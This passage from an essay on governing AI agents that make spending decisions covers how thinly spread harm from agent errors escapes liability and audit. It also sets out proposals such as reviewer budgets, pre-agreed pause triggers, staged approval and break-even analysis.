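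*AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, a Bain brief by Gutierrez (2026), warns that AI agents make spending decisions in real time and that financial controls have trouble keeping up. Auditors may push companies to fix this, but they care about errors large enough to mislead investors. If an insurer that pays $1 billion in claims a year wrongly refuses $1 million of them, the error is 0.1% of the total. An error that small might never concern the auditors, even if it matters a great deal to the customers.

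### Harm that nobody charges for

Liability, insurance and accounting rules all work poorly when harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. Suppose an AI agent underpays 20,000 customers by $60 each, a total of $1.2 million. A quarter of them notice, and a fifth of those complain and get their money back. The company refunds $60,000, or 5% of the harm. A reviewer who would have prevented all the underpayments costs $80,000, so the company saves $20,000 by not employing one.

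Few people would hire a lawyer over a $60 loss. A regulator or a class action can combine many small losses, as happened in Michigan, but someone first has to discover that the losses have a common cause. That is even harder when people never learn what they lost. A rejected job applicant cannot see how the system treated everyone else, and usually cannot prove that a fair decision would have led to a job. Insurers have no claims history to use in pricing such harm.

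Checking a random sample of decisions and telling the people affected about any errors would reveal more of this harm. But a company that bears only 5% of the cost has little reason to look for the rest. This is probably the strongest argument for legal duties to test and report, since under liability alone a company benefits from not knowing about the harm.

### Changing how companies approve projects

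Companies could also change their own rules for approving AI projects. No published trial appears to have measured whether such changes preserve useful review of AI. Four proposals seem worth testing, though indirect evidence supports some more than others.

Every business case could give a range for the expected loss from errors, with and without reviewers. This option has the best experimental support, since Chang and colleagues found that a range influences people as a single figure does. But finance chiefs may give less weight to a figure that headquarters cannot verify.

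A company could also set aside part of a project's savings for review, in a budget that the project's manager cannot cut. Ten percent of the unchecked agent's $1.2 million payroll saving would pay for one reviewer to sample claims, with $40,000 left for planted errors and outside tests. This is only a proposal, and it could protect reviewers who catch nothing, so the budget should probably expire unless they can show a reasonable catch rate.

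Utah's agreements are a working example of the third proposal, which is to decide in advance what would make the company pause an agent. The claims department, for example, might pause its agent if a reviewer finds two serious errors within four weeks. If the reviewer samples 200 claims a week and notices 40% of the errors, an agent that makes one serious error per thousand claims would trigger a false alarm about once every two years. If an update made the agent misread another 2% of claims, the reviewer would have about an 85% chance of finding two errors within two weeks. Agreeing on the rule beforehand matters because a manager with a savings target can always explain away two errors.

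The fourth proposal is to approve a project provisionally and require a second approval after the company has measured its results. Utah also does this, and about a quarter of Deloitte's companies do something similar by funding a pilot before committing more money. The pilot's goals would have to include errors as well as speed. The company should also wait for the second approval before it cuts the reviewers' jobs. Otherwise it will have no one to measure the errors, and it will have to hire people again if it reverses the decision.

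Staged approval can cost more than it is worth. Keeping all five reviewers for an extra six months would cost the department $200,000, and most of that would be wasted if the agent were very accurate. A formal second approval would be excessive for an agent that answers questions about opening hours.

### When a made-up number misleads

Requiring a figure in every business case encourages people to invent one. A manager who wants to cut the reviewers could make up an expected loss of $20,000 a year. That might do more damage than leaving the space blank, because the finance chief can at least see that a blank is missing something. Robodebt's precise savings forecast rested on an assumption that nobody had properly tested.

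A range is only a partial answer. The finance chiefs in Graham's research gave ranges for stock market returns that turned out to be far too narrow. People this overconfident about something they follow closely may do no better when estimating ranges for a new AI system.

It helps to ask for a break-even point instead of a forecast. The claims reviewers, for example, pay for themselves at a loss of about $2,860 per error. Managers can debate the assumptions behind that figure without claiming to know the exact loss. If plausible estimates of the cost per error run from $500 to $10,000, managers should state in the business case that they don't know whether the reviewers pay for themselves. The company could then pay for a closer study of past errors before it decides. Someone who does not benefit from the savings should choose the assumptions, and measured results should replace them as soon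 as possible.

None of this works well for a disaster that might happen once in fifty years. A pilot won't reveal its probability, and managers can use a break-even calculation only to work out which guess they need to make. For such risks, a company can restrict what the system is able to do, as Utah did with acne drugs. Capping an agent's payments at $10,000 per claim and $200,000 per day, for example, limits the loss from a fault that nobody predicted. But these caps don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.
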